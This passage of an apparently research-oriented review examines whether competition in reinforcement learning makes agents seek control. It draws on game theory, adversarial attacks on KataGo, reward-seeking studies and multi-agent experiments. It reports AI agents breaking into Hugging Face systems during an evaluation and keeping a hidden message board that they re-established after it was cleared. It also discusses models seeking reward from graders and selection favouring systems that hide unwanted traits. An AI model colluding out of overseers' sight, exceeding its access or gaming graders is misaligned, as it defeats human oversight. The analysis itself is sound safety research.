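The sum $a+b$ shrinks while the difference $a-b$ grows, so the pair stays balanced only if $a$ and $b$ start equal and chance never makes them differ. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) draws the same distinction in general terms, using one form of the dynamics for interchangeable agents from a single population and another for players with separate strategies. The economist Reinhard Selten had proved the biological counterpart in 1980, showing that no random mixture is evolutionarily stable when contestants always occupy distinct roles.

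Reddi and Vinnicombe's crossing agents learned separately and split this way. An observer who saw only the trained agents could easily mistake one agent's luck for a stronger drive to dominate.

More rivals weaken the effect. Suppose eleven separate learners meet at random, one playing Hawk 60% of the time and the rest 50%. Each of the other ten faces opponents that play Hawk 51% of the time on average, so Dove scores only half a point more than Hawk, compared with five points more when there were two agents. The learners can still specialise, but more slowly, so chance has more time to affect the outcome.

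Exploration can prevent the split. In many algorithms, a setting called temperature controls how often an agent tries actions that look worse. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) credits Leonardos and Piliouras with showing that exploration can change which equilibria are stable. For the two learners here, the standard equations for learning with a temperature make the even mixture stable above a temperature of 12.5. At that level, an agent that finds one action worth 5 more than the other chooses it only about 60% of the time. The split can still appear if developers lower the temperature later in training, as they often do.

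Sharing a policy doesn't guarantee equality either. If the copies can see who arrived first, one network can learn the Bourgeois rule and play both owner and intruder, raising the average payoff from 12.5 to 25. The calculation above also assumes that training credits each copy only with its own payoff. If training credits every copy with the team's total, the average payoff per copy is $25-50x^2$, which is highest when nobody plays Hawk. So two developers could train the same network on the same contest and get copies that play Hawk half the time or never, depending on whether they reward individual or team payoffs.

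Many multi-agent experiments use independent learners, which treat other agents as part of the environment. Bloembergen and colleagues point out that this removes the convergence guarantees of single-agent learning, because each agent's best policy changes as the others learn. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states that the single-agent model is correct if the other agents' policies are frozen but fails if they are learning.

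### Behaviour that training strengthens by accident

A policy can also acquire a behaviour that its reward never targeted. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes "trait hitchhiking", in which training amplifies or suppresses a trait because it tends to accompany rewarded behaviour. The paper introduces the idea with male long-tailed widowbirds, which have tails about half a metre long that females prefer.

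They show that the Price equation, which biologists use to track the average value of a trait from one generation to the next, also describes training. Let $s$ measure how strongly an output shows some trait, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which an update changes that output's probability. For a trait that depends only on the output itself, the average level $T$ changes by

$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

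The trait becomes more common whenever the outputs that show it become more probable, for whatever reason. Suppose an agent stands in the gap in 20% of its episodes and an update makes those episodes 10% more probable. It will then stand there in 22% of its episodes. The equation gives the same result whether blocking the rival helped or the best food happened to grow beside the gap.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the model earned reward only for correct answers, whether or not it agreed with the suggestion. Training lasted 100 updates, and they varied how often the suggestion was right. When it was right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. The equation closely matched this change.

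This is relevant to the persistence claim because a learned habit persists where it lowers the score. Two differences limit the comparison. First, copying a suggestion that is right half the time helps a model that struggles with arithmetic, so the habit contributed to success rather than just accompanying it. Second, the model could tell that a suggestion was wrong only by doing the sum, whereas an agent in the gap can see that its rival has gone. A habit should be easier to lose when a visible cue marks the change, provided training included cases where the cue mattered.

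Soubki and colleagues also trained a much simpler policy, a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, to see how an unrewarded trait would change. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones. A trait that none of the available actions showed could not change.

### A model of guarding

A small model, original to this report, can express the argument that competition teaches agents to seek influence as protection. An agent controls a passage to its food, and guarding the passage lowers its payoff by 2. A share $q$ of opponents is hostile. A hostile opponent lowers the agent's payoff by 10 if the passage is unguarded and does no harm if it is guarded. Other opponents never do harm.

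Guarding always loses an agent 2, while going unguarded loses it $10q$ on average, so an agent that maximises average reward guards only if $q$ exceeds 20%. An agent trained for the worst case compares the certain loss of 2 with a possible loss of 10. It guards even if only 1% of opponents are hostile, giving up 2 to avoid an average loss of 0.1.

Some training objectives fall in between. An agent that is scored by the average of its worst 5% of episodes should begin guarding when $q$ passes 1%. At that point, one in five of those worst episodes contains a raid, so their average loss is 2, the same as guarding. How cautious a policy becomes therefore depends a great deal on how training weights bad outcomes, even if the opponents stay the same.

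Guarding could have any of these explanations:

| Why the agent guards | If 1% of opponents are hostile | If it can see that it is alone |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance: guarding raises average reward | Leaves the passage open | Leaves the passage open |
| Worst-case objective: training weights the worst outcome | Guards | Leaves it open, if training covered safe situations |
| Habit: earlier training made guarding persist | May guard, if raids used to be common | Keeps guarding |

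Only the last row supports the persistence claim. An insurer that meets a hostile opponent in 30% of its episodes and a worst-case agent that meets one in 1% show the same outward behaviour.

A longer horizon makes protection more worthwhile if the protection lasts. Suppose the agent can give up 2 units of reward once for a permanent barrier, and a raid can come at each step with probability $q$. Without the barrier, its expected discounted loss is $10q/(1-\gamma)$. The barrier is worth building when $q$ exceeds $0.2(1-\gamma)$, which is 2% at γ = 0.9 and 0.2% at γ = 0.99. Long-horizon agents can therefore have good reason to guard against very rare threats even without a worst-case objective. If the agent must instead give up 2 units at every step to stand guard, the threshold remains 20% at any horizon. A longer horizon therefore favours durable forms of control, such as a lock or a wall,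 over standing watch.

It also matters that hostile opponents learn. Suppose a raider gains 10 at an open passage, loses 5 at a guarded one and gets nothing if it stays away. In equilibrium, opponents raid 20% of the time, which makes guarding and not guarding equally good for the agent, and the agent guards two thirds of the time, which makes raiding and staying away equally good for opponents. Separate learners that follow replicator dynamics cycle instead of settling at this equilibrium. Guarding makes raids unprofitable, so raids become rare, the agent guards less, and the raiders return. If the payoff lost by guarding drops to 1, the equilibrium rate of raids falls to 10%, but the agent still guards two thirds of the time.

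Habits can survive these quiet periods because a cautious agent rarely tests whether caution is still needed. An agent that guards in 999 episodes out of 1,000 leaves the passage open only once, so it has little chance to learn that the raiders have gone. Under replicator dynamics with no raiders left, it takes about three times as long to drop to guarding half the time as an agent that starts at 90%. The habit eventually fades if training continues, but once training stops, the policy keeps whatever level of guarding it had reached.

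Agents can learn to guard the passage even when nobody is hostile. Suppose that two neighbours each earn 4 if both leave it open. An agent that guards earns 3 whatever its neighbour does, and one that leaves the passage open while the other guards earns nothing, because it can't get through. Leaving it open is better only if the neighbour does so more than 75% of the time. Two learners that start by leaving it open half the time will both drift towards guarding and end up with 3 each instead of 4. More generally, Garrido-Merchán says that noisy independent learners tend to select the equilibrium that is safer under uncertainty, even if everyone would earn more in another.

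Guarding is also just one way to protect the food. If hiding it reduces reward by 1 and works just as well, both the reward maximiser and the worst-case agent will prefer to hide it. It is unknown how often control would sacrifice less reward than other forms of protection in ordinary training settings.

### Does competition produce robust policies?

Theory gives good reason to expect self-play to produce robust policies in two-player constant-sum games, because a Nash equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent, including a hostile one. If self-play reached such an equilibrium, it would amount to worst-case training. In practice, it may not reach one. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a policy that trains only against its latest version can learn paper, then scissors, then rock, beating its predecessor each time without becoming harder to beat.

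Pinto, Davidson and colleagues introduced a more deliberate method in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). One policy controlled a simulated walking or hopping robot while a second applied forces to its body. The second policy's reward was the negative of the first's, and the two trained in turn. The robots coped better than conventionally trained ones when the experimenters changed mass or friction, and they performed better even without an adversary. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), Vinitsky, Du and colleagues found that training against a single adversary often left a policy exploitable by new ones, and that training against a population of adversaries worked better.

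These robots became robust without gaining influence. They had no way to restrain the adversary, so they could only learn to keep their balance. This is the clearest experimental reason to separate the two steps in the protection argument. Opposition can teach an agent to withstand interference, but the agent will learn to control its opponent only if the environment makes that possible.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, extended the idea to a league of opponents (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). The main agents played against one another and against earlier versions of the league's players, meeting difficult opponents more often. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. An exploiter only had to expose a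 flaw for the main agents to repair, not play well against everyone. AlphaStar reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. It had first learned by imitating human games, so the league didn't discover all its strategies from scratch.

In 2022, DeepMind's DeepNash learned the board game Stratego with a method closer to evolutionary theory. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues modified the rewards so that replicator-like learning would settle near an equilibrium instead of circling it. The program reached the top three on an online platform with expert human players. Both systems show that competition can produce broad robustness if designers work to prevent cycling, which makes robustness less likely to be the default result.

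The best-known failure is in Go. KataGo learned by self-play and became far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, mostly by luring it into losing a large group of stones arranged in a ring. It won by finding positions that self-play rarely visits, not by being a better Go player, since human amateurs could easily beat it. A strong human player later learned the method and used it to beat KataGo unaided.

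KataGo's developers added such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence, a different network design, and repeated rounds of training against new attackers. These defences stopped some known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defended version, usually with another form of the ring attack.

Self-play in Go is about as purely competitive as training can be, yet it produced protection mainly against the opponents that appeared in training. Training among rivals therefore does not guarantee protection against all possible rivals. A policy may learn specific counters without ever developing a general tendency to secure its position. Narrow protection is still enough for the agent in the gap. If raiders in training always came through the gap, the agent would learn to hold it without needing a general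 drive for influence.

### What varied training favours

Varied training might favour something more general than specific counters, and researchers have made different predictions about what. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader will score highly and does that.

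An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* shows why variety could have this effect. If 1,000 updates are spread evenly over 10 environments, a habit that helps in only one of them receives 100 updates, while a way of reasoning that helps everywhere can benefit from all 1,000. If the same updates are spread over 500 environments, each local habit receives only two. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training, if the training is varied enough. One commenter on the original post noted that this requires what a model learns in one environment to transfer to others more easily than the model can learn each local skill.

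Seeking control could also be a general strategy. Whether it beats reward-seeking depends on how consistently control is rewarded. Suppose that gaining control adds 1 to an agent's score in 70 of 100 environments and subtracts 1 in the other 30. An agent that always seeks control scores 40. An agent that works out what each grader rewards, and takes control only where that raises its score, gets 70, or 50 if working this out subtracts 0.2 in every environment. If control is rewarded in 90 environments instead, the first agent scores 80 and the second scores 70 after the same deduction, so always seeking control does better. On this reasoning, power-seeking becomes a default only where control is almost always rewarded, and a few environments that penalise it could shift training towards a more selective strategy.

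Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training favours because they lead to behaviour that training reinforces. It doesn't regard these motivations as inevitable, and one countermeasure it mentions is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that a usually unwanted behaviour is acceptable in that setting, which makes the model less likely to generalise the behaviour to other settings. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* says that long-horizon reinforcement learning on agent tasks creates pressure to seek power as a means to other goals, but that fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour could remove the tendency. The final policy would then depend on the order and strength of the training stages as well as the competition within each stage.

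Empowerment supports a different prediction, that agents could come to value control directly. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005). It is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can transmit to what it later observes:

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$$

where $A$ is the agent's action or sequence of actions, $S'$ is what it observes afterwards, and $I$ is the information that one carries about the other. If actions have certain and distinguishable results, empowerment is just the logarithm of the number of results the agent can bring about. An agent that can reach four spots has 2 bits, and one that a rival has confined to two has 1 bit. Unlike POWER, the measure needs no assumptions about rewards.

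Evolution could plausibly build in such a drive, because offspring come too rarely and too late to guide an animal from day to day. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto simulated something similar by searching for the internal reward functions that led learning agents to eat the most over a lifetime. In one setting, boxes contained food only later in the agents' lives. The best reward functions encouraged agents to open boxes from the start, while they were still empty, so that the agents had the skill when food arrived.

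The search in that study chose between reward functions, as evolution does. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps the reward fixed and adjusts the policy, so it has no equally direct way to create a new drive. The biological case for a built-in drive therefore doesn't automatically apply to training, though a large network might still come to represent control as worth pursuing if doing so helped across enough tasks.

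These predictions differ when controlling the gap lowers the agent's score and the agent knows it. A reward-seeking agent should then give up the gap, while an agent with an empowerment drive should hold it despite the lower score. An agent with a local habit should hold it if the map resembles its training maps, and otherwise behave unpredictably.

The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found that later versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3. Neither study was designed to vary competition with rivals.

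### Selection among AI systems

Selection can also act on whole systems, as companies copy successful models and retire others. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that this process meets the conditions for evolution because AI systems vary, new versions retain features of old ones, and some versions spread more than others. Competition between companies and between militaries would then favour systems that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power. Hendrycks calls a system "selfish" if it promotes its own spread at the expense of others, whether or not it has selfish feelings. Cooperation could evolve too, but he doubts that its usual causes, such as kinship and the exchange of favours, would protect humans once AI systems had more to gain from each other than from humans.

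This argument doesn't require any single training run to produce power-seeking. Suppose a pushy version of an assistant and a deferential one start with the same number of users, and the pushy version's user count grows 10% each month relative to the other's. The pushy version will have about three times as many users after a year and almost ten times as many after two. Customers' choices alone can produce this gap, even if training treated both versions alike.

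Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object in *The selfish machine?* (2024) that AI development looks more like domestication than like evolution in the wild. Breeders made dogs docile by choosing which animals reproduced, and developers can likewise select for obedience. They argue that even a ruthless market needn't favour selfish systems if intelligent people do the selecting. They agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AI systems went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision.

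The disagreement is partly about quantities. In the example above, if developers withdrew 10% of the pushy version's deployments each month, its growth factor relative to the deferential version would be $1.1\times0.9=0.99$, and its share would slowly fall. But developers would have to recognise pushiness, and if they removed only the systems in which it was easy to see, they would also be selecting for systems that hide it. Domestication is therefore a good model for traits that buyers and developers can observe, but not for traits that appear only when nobody is checking. Buyers also don't always want docility, since a firm might prefer an agent that bargains ruthlessly on its behalf.

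Anderson applies a similar argument to groups of AI agents acting outside human control, and expects these groups to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources and is less likely to succeed alone, so it has more reason to recruit or coerce others. If agents in a group sometimes acquire new goals, ambitious goals should spread most, because they give an agent more reason to want influence. When developers or accidents break groups up, those with the most persistent goals should survive.

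The main evidence comes from an incident in which OpenAI agents, during a cybersecurity evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents set up a hidden message board and shared attack methods on it. Anderson reports that they seem to have sought each other out mainly after getting stuck, which fits the idea that groups form around goals too hard for one agent. OpenAI cleared the first message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually re-established it, which fits the idea that such groups survive disruption. But the group's goal never grew beyond obtaining the answers to its evaluation, and Anderson acknowledges that this counts against the predicted drift.

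Anderson's step from persistence to ambition seems the weakest. A group can pursue a small goal stubbornly, as this one did, and a group with large ambitions may attract attention and be easier to stop. The evidence about spread is also confounded, because the agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat and so may have been unusually receptive to what they read there. Anderson leaves open whether ambitious goals spread more readily than modest ones after accounting for how often agents try to spread them. An experiment could answer this by giving groups goals of different sizes and the same number of attempts to recruit.

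## Reinforcement learning experiments with competing agents

Between 2017 and 2024, several research groups trained small neural networks from scratch in simple games with rivals. In most of these games, agents had some means of controlling one another, such as a beam, a lock or a doorway, but earned no direct reward for using it. The results therefore bear most directly on the learning claim, because agents could only have learned to control others through rewards for something else, such as food or winning.

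### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced Gathering in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). It is a two-player forerunner of the apple game described at the start of this discussion. Each apple earns 1 point and grows back after a fixed delay. Two hits from an agent's beam remove the other agent for a set number of steps. As in the later game, a hit changes neither agent's score.

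Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps with different regrowth and removal times, then measured how often the agents fired. Each agent learned with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward from each action, and treated the other agent as part of the environment. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and the discount factor γ was normally 0.99.

Agents fired most where apples grew back slowly and a hit removed the rival for a long time. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the firing rate changed with further training, it almost always rose.

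Agents with a higher γ also fired more, probably because the benefit of firing comes only later. In an invented example, two agents each collect half an apple per step. One spends 10 steps hunting down the other, collecting nothing, and then collects a whole apple per step for 25 steps. At γ = 0.99, the hunter gives up 4.8 discounted apples and gains 10.0 from the extra half apple per step. At γ = 0.9, it gives up 3.3 and gains only 1.6, so training wouldn't strengthen the behaviour. In the experiments, when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even agents with a high γ didn't learn to attack, because removing the rival gained them nothing.

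Agents with larger networks also fired more because, according to Leibo and colleagues, aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience fired less, apparently because extra practice helps more with dodging than with aiming.

Network size had the opposite effect in their second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves chase a prey animal. When one wolf touches the prey, each wolf near the prey earns a reward, which is larger if both are there. Raising the bonus for joint captures, or widening the area that counted as near, made them more common. In some runs the wolves met before hunting, and in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. Wolves with larger networks cooperated more, because hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone.

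This complicates any claim about defaults. Leibo and colleagues describe cooperation as the easier "default" to learn in situations like Gathering, and defection as easier in situations like Wolfpack. More capable learners moved away from the easier behaviour, becoming more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. A higher γ, however, reduced cooperation in both games. The paper doesn't explain the Wolfpack result, which is puzzling because agents that give more weight to future rewards should be more willing to wait for a partner.

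To see what incentives the agents faced, Leibo and colleagues matched policies that had learned to fire often against policies that had learned to fire rarely. Where the average scores formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma: each agent scored higher by being aggressive, whatever the other did, but both scored higher when neither was aggressive than when both were. An aggressive agent could take all the apples from a peaceful rival, while an agent facing an aggressive rival could get some time alone with the apples by firing back.

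A simple calculation, not taken from the paper, shows why these incentives differ from those in Hawk and Dove. Let $g$ be the number of apples that the shooter gains and the victim loses when a hit succeeds, and let $k$ be the number that an agent misses while aiming. If both agents fire, each is equally likely to hit first. Compared with sharing peacefully, the average payoffs are:

| Payoff to | Against an agent that fires | Against a peaceful agent |
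|---|---|---|
| An agent that fires | $-k$ | $g-k$ |
| A peaceful agent | $-g$ | $0$ |

Whenever $g$ exceeds $k$, an agent does better by firing whether or not its opponent fires, although two agents that both fire end up worse off than two that don't. In the animal models, a Dove can retreat unharmed from a Hawk, which keeps some Doves in the population, but a peaceful agent in Gathering can still be shot. Games with a long-range weapon and nowhere to hide therefore favour aggression more than the animal models do.

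### The commons game

Perolat and colleagues extended the apple game, Gathering, to twelve agents. Apples began to run short after about 900 episodes, and at the worst point the agents collected less than half as many as they had when moving at random. The shortage drove them to use their beams. Conflict began around episode 1,500 and, as training continued, spread to conditions in which apples were more and more plentiful.

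Firing probably spread to times of plenty because it was still useful, not out of habit, as the rivals were still there and still overharvesting. Apples left on the map help new ones grow, so an agent can benefit from removing a rival before a shortage starts. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents used up their apples much sooner. With the beam enabled, the total harvest recovered as conflict increased, and eventually slightly exceeded its original level, because fewer agents were eating at any one time.

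With twelve agents, the shooter also gets a smaller share of the benefit from each hit. If the eleven remaining agents shared the freed apples equally, the shooter would get one eleventh of them but bear the whole loss from aiming. It would do better to clear rivals from its own surroundings, where it can collect most of the apples they leave. Holding an area can therefore earn more reward than attacking at random.

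Perolat and colleagues produced exactly this behaviour in an experiment where only one of the twelve agents could fire. That agent learned to keep the others out of a small area, where it let the apples regrow, and it collected more than they did. The other agents stripped most of the remaining map. This is clear evidence that an agent can learn to hold territory when its only reward is food. However, the experimenters had given this agent a unique advantage, so it never risked being shot.

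When all twelve agents could fire, defensible entrances alone didn't produce lasting inequality. On a map with four equally rich regions, each with one entrance, the early leader's advantage eventually faded. On a similar map where apples grew more densely in one region, the other agents never caught up with the leader.

Perolat and colleagues also compared policies that used the beam with policies that didn't. Late in training, an agent did better with a policy that used the beam, no matter how many others did the same. But the group collected the most apples when seven agents did not use it. Individual learning had therefore led to more conflict than was good for the group, even though some conflict protected the apples.

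The researchers also trained one agent alone, on a smaller map, and it learned to harvest sustainably. This suggests that the shortages came from competition rather than an inability to plan ahead. The experiment isn't a control for power-seeking, because the researchers didn't then add a rival that the agent had reason to exclude.

### Territory in Melting Pot

In the game Territory, unlike in the apple games, a defeated agent does not soon return. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) included Territory in the first version of its test suite. Nine agents claim blocks of a resource by touching or colouring them. After 100 steps, a claimed block starts to give its owner an average of 0.01 points per step, so a block held for a whole 1,000-step episode earns about 9 points.

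Agents here are rewarded directly for holding blocks, so claiming them isn't evidence of power-seeking. Their use of the weapon is more informative, because hitting an agent or destroying a block earns the shooter no points. An agent hit by the beam is out for the rest of the episode and loses all its claims, and two hits on a block destroy it permanently. In the version called Territory: Rooms, each agent starts in its own room and can live peacefully on the blocks around it or break through into a neighbour's room.

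Leibo and colleagues trained groups of agents for a billion steps, then tested them among unfamiliar agents with no further learning. To create aggressive opponents for Rooms, they trained agents with the ordinary reward alongside others rewarded for aggression and destruction. The ordinary agents also became fairly aggressive but stayed mainly interested in territory. The table gives average scores for agents trained with three learning algorithms and for two reference agents.

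| Agent | With its training group | In a group visited by one aggressor | Alone among eight aggressors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 236.3 | 186.4 | 27.3 |
| OPRE | 220.3 | 158.0 | 6.2 |
| V-MPO | 54.4 | 128.0 | 5.7 |
| Trained on the test itself | – | 203.8 | 273.4 |
| Random actions | 10.4 | 9.1 | 1.8 |

The aggressive opponents are the closest example in these experiments to the protection argument, since they had an ordinary reward and became aggressive when trained among hostile agents. They apparently stayed aggressive without the agents rewarded for violence, since Leibo and colleagues describe them as very likely to fight among themselves. But the paper gives no firing rates for them and doesn't compare them with agents trained among peaceful ones. They also still faced armed opponents in the tests, so their aggression may have remained useful. Because the designers deliberately rewarded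 some agents for violence, the result doesn't show that such hostility would arise by default.

Ordinary competition also provided little protection. The A3C agents lost almost nine tenths of their usual score when each was placed alone among aggressors, much as KataGo failed against unfamiliar attacks. An agent trained in that setting scored 273.4, more than any of the groups earned among themselves. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a visitor there should often wait for its neighbours to fight and then take the territory of those eliminated. If the trained agent did this, it profited from conflict between others rather than just defending itself.

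Training the same algorithms with a shared reward helps to separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of other agents being present. In Rooms, V-MPO agents with a shared reward scored 233.3 together, compared with 54.4 for those with individual rewards. A3C agents did slightly worse with a shared reward, scoring 199.4 compared with 236.3. If rivalry caused the V-MPO gap, then its harm depended on the learning algorithm as well as the game.

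Whether agents can defend a resource makes a larger difference in the suite's apple games. On an open map, V-MPO agents with individual rewards averaged 16.3, less than the 30.0 earned by agents moving at random, while V-MPO agents with a shared reward averaged 65.7. On a map with rooms that one agent could guard, those with individual rewards averaged 99.4 and those with shared rewards 26.1. The maps differ in layout, so the comparison isn't exact, but it fits the finding that exclusion can prevent overharvesting. Exclusion is harder when two agents must guard a room together. Leibo and colleagues found that agents had difficulty learning to trust each other, so they created suitable partners by penalising agents for crossing the middle of the room.

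### Hide-and-seek

In hide-and-seek, agents can't remove each other, but they can control objects that the other team needs. In the version that Baker and colleagues studied most, only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. An episode lasted 240 steps, and for the first 96 the seekers couldn't move and neither team earned points. After that, the hiders gained points only while all of them were out of the seekers' sight.

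All the agents used copies of one policy, which trained by self-play. Its behaviour passed through six stages:

1. Hiders ran away and seekers chased them.
2. After about 25 million episodes, hiders pushed boxes together or against walls, locked them and hid inside.
3. After another 75 million, seekers learned to move ramps up to these shelters and jump in.
4. After 10 million more, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before building.
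5. After 380 million episodes in total, seekers used the locked ramps to climb onto loose boxes, then rode the boxes to the shelter. The simulated physics allowed an agent to move a box while standing on it.
6. Hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built a shelter.

The hiders controlled these objects only to win, which is good evidence for the learning claim. As the seekers found new uses for objects, the hiders also extended their control from the parts of the shelter to the ramps and then to every box. But they locked the ramps only after the seekers had started using them, so they seem to have learned responses to specific threats. An agent with a general drive to control useful objects might have locked the ramps earlier.

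The behaviour also needed a long time horizon. A hider that locks a ramp at step 20 can't benefit from it for about 76 steps. Baker and colleagues used a discount factor of γ = 0.998, so a reward 76 steps away keeps about 86% of its value. At γ = 0.9, it would keep about 0.03%.

The results also depended on how varied the environment was. Ramp-locking appeared when walls, positions and other features varied between episodes, but only two stages appeared with one agent per team, a fixed layout and no walls. Training also failed when each update used too little experience. Researchers who used a simple competitive setting and a small training budget might therefore have concluded that agents don't learn to deny resources to rivals.

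In another version, seekers earned 3 points for every food pellet they ate, and hiders lost the same amount. The food was spread over a large central area, and Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a wall around as much of it as possible. Instead, while the seekers couldn't move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and trapped them there with boxes. This resembles the dead-end corridor in the computed maze, except that these agents learned the behaviour.

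The hiders could protect the food in two ways, and they learned the one that controlled the seekers. This was unusually easy because the rules left the seekers helpless for the first half of the episode. In a different version, which rewarded hiders for eating food themselves, they learned to fence off a central feeding area if its sides were a fifth as long as the arena's. If its sides were a quarter as long, they ignored the food and built only a small shelter. They controlled the resource when it was easy enough to enclose, as expected of agents that seek control for the reward it brings.

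To find out what general skills the hide-and-seek agents had learned, Baker and colleagues retrained them on five tasks without opponents. They compared these agents with agents trained from scratch and agents previously rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states.

| Task | Agents first trained in hide-and-seek |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Lock four boxes in a hidden order | Slightly better than both |
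| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Remember how many boxes went each way | Slightly worse than agents trained to explore |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as agents from scratch, but learned more slowly |

The weak result on shelter-building is surprising, since hiders had practised it for millions of episodes. Baker and colleagues think the agents reused ways of representing the scene rather than whole skills. On the tasks that involved placing boxes or building, agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as agents from later stages. These results don't support the idea that competition taught the agents a general skill of controlling objects.

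These tests don't show a general desire for control either, because each task gave its own reward for handling objects. A test of whether hiders keep locking ramps when it gains them nothing would have put them in an arena without seekers. The agents trained to explore can't be used to isolate the effect of competition, because they had a different reward from the hiders as well as no opponents.

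### Dominance hierarchies

Competition can also produce a dominance hierarchy with little fighting. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained groups of six agents in a game called Chicken Coop. In each episode the agents form random pairs, and each sees only its opponent's identity before choosing Hawk or Dove. A Hawk that meets a Dove earns 5 and the Dove loses 2. Two Doves earn nothing, and two Hawks lose 10 each.

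Each agent had its own network and learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change a policy. In the sample populations that the paper plots, every pair settled into fixed roles, with one agent usually playing Hawk and the other usually playing Dove. Two separate learners split the same way in the Hawk and Dove equations. If both agents used the random equilibrium strategy, they would each play Hawk 38% of the time and lose an average of 0.77 points. Agents in a settled pair gain an average of 1.5 points each, although the subordinate agent always loses 2.

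Across 300 populations, Rachum and colleagues found 248 different hierarchies. None appeared more than three times, so which hierarchy formed depended largely on chance. But 231 of the 248 were straight rankings from top to bottom, far more than chance would produce. There are 32,768 ways to decide who dominates whom in a group of six, and only 720 of them, about 2%, are straight rankings. The other 17 hierarchies contained cycles in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A.

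One plausible explanation is that an agent uses the same network against all its opponents. If playing Hawk succeeds against one of them, the update may make the agent more likely to play Hawk against the rest. This would be an artificial version of the winner effect in crayfish and fish. Rachum and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they do show that dominance relationships depend on agents recognising each other. The relationships became weaker as the experimenters replaced an opponent's identity with a random one more often.

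The hierarchies could also pass to new agents. When Rachum and colleagues placed two experienced agents among four untrained ones, the new agents typically reproduced about 80% of the original dominance relationships among themselves, compared with about 50% expected by chance. An experienced agent keeps playing Hawk against newcomers in the positions it used to dominate, so they lose 10 points whenever they fight back.

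However, each episode has only one round and a dominant agent earns its 5 points immediately, so playing Hawk isn't a sacrifice for later influence. High rank also takes no effort to maintain, unlike in many animals. The experiment shows that competition can create a stable inequality between identical learners, but not that they learn to pursue rank when they have to give something up for it.

### Exchange and tolerated theft

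Agents without weapons can find other ways to influence each other. Garbus and Pollack (2023), in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put four agents in a world with fruit on one side and greens on the other. An agent earns 1 point per step if it eats both foods and 0.1 if it eats only one. Staying out at night brings a heavy penalty, so the agents gather around a campfire, where they can drop and pick up food but can't fight.

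The agents learned separately with PPO. For about 55,000 rounds of training they hardly ever exchanged food. They then learned to trade by dropping half a unit each, swapping places and picking up what the other had left. When the experimenters took over one agent and tried to cheat its usual partner, the partner always took back its food, but a third agent from outside the pair could steal from seven of the eight pairs.

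In one of five main trials, two agents harvested the same patch of fruit and a third gathered greens alone. The third agent learned to drop some greens for one of the fruit-gatherers and trade with the other while the first collected the gift. When Garbus and Pollack prevented the gift, the agent that usually received it stood in the way of the trade and intercepted food. They compare the gift to tolerated theft, in which an animal gives up food because defending it would be worse than losing it. Similar behaviour appeared in three of ten further trials with unequal supplies of the two foods.

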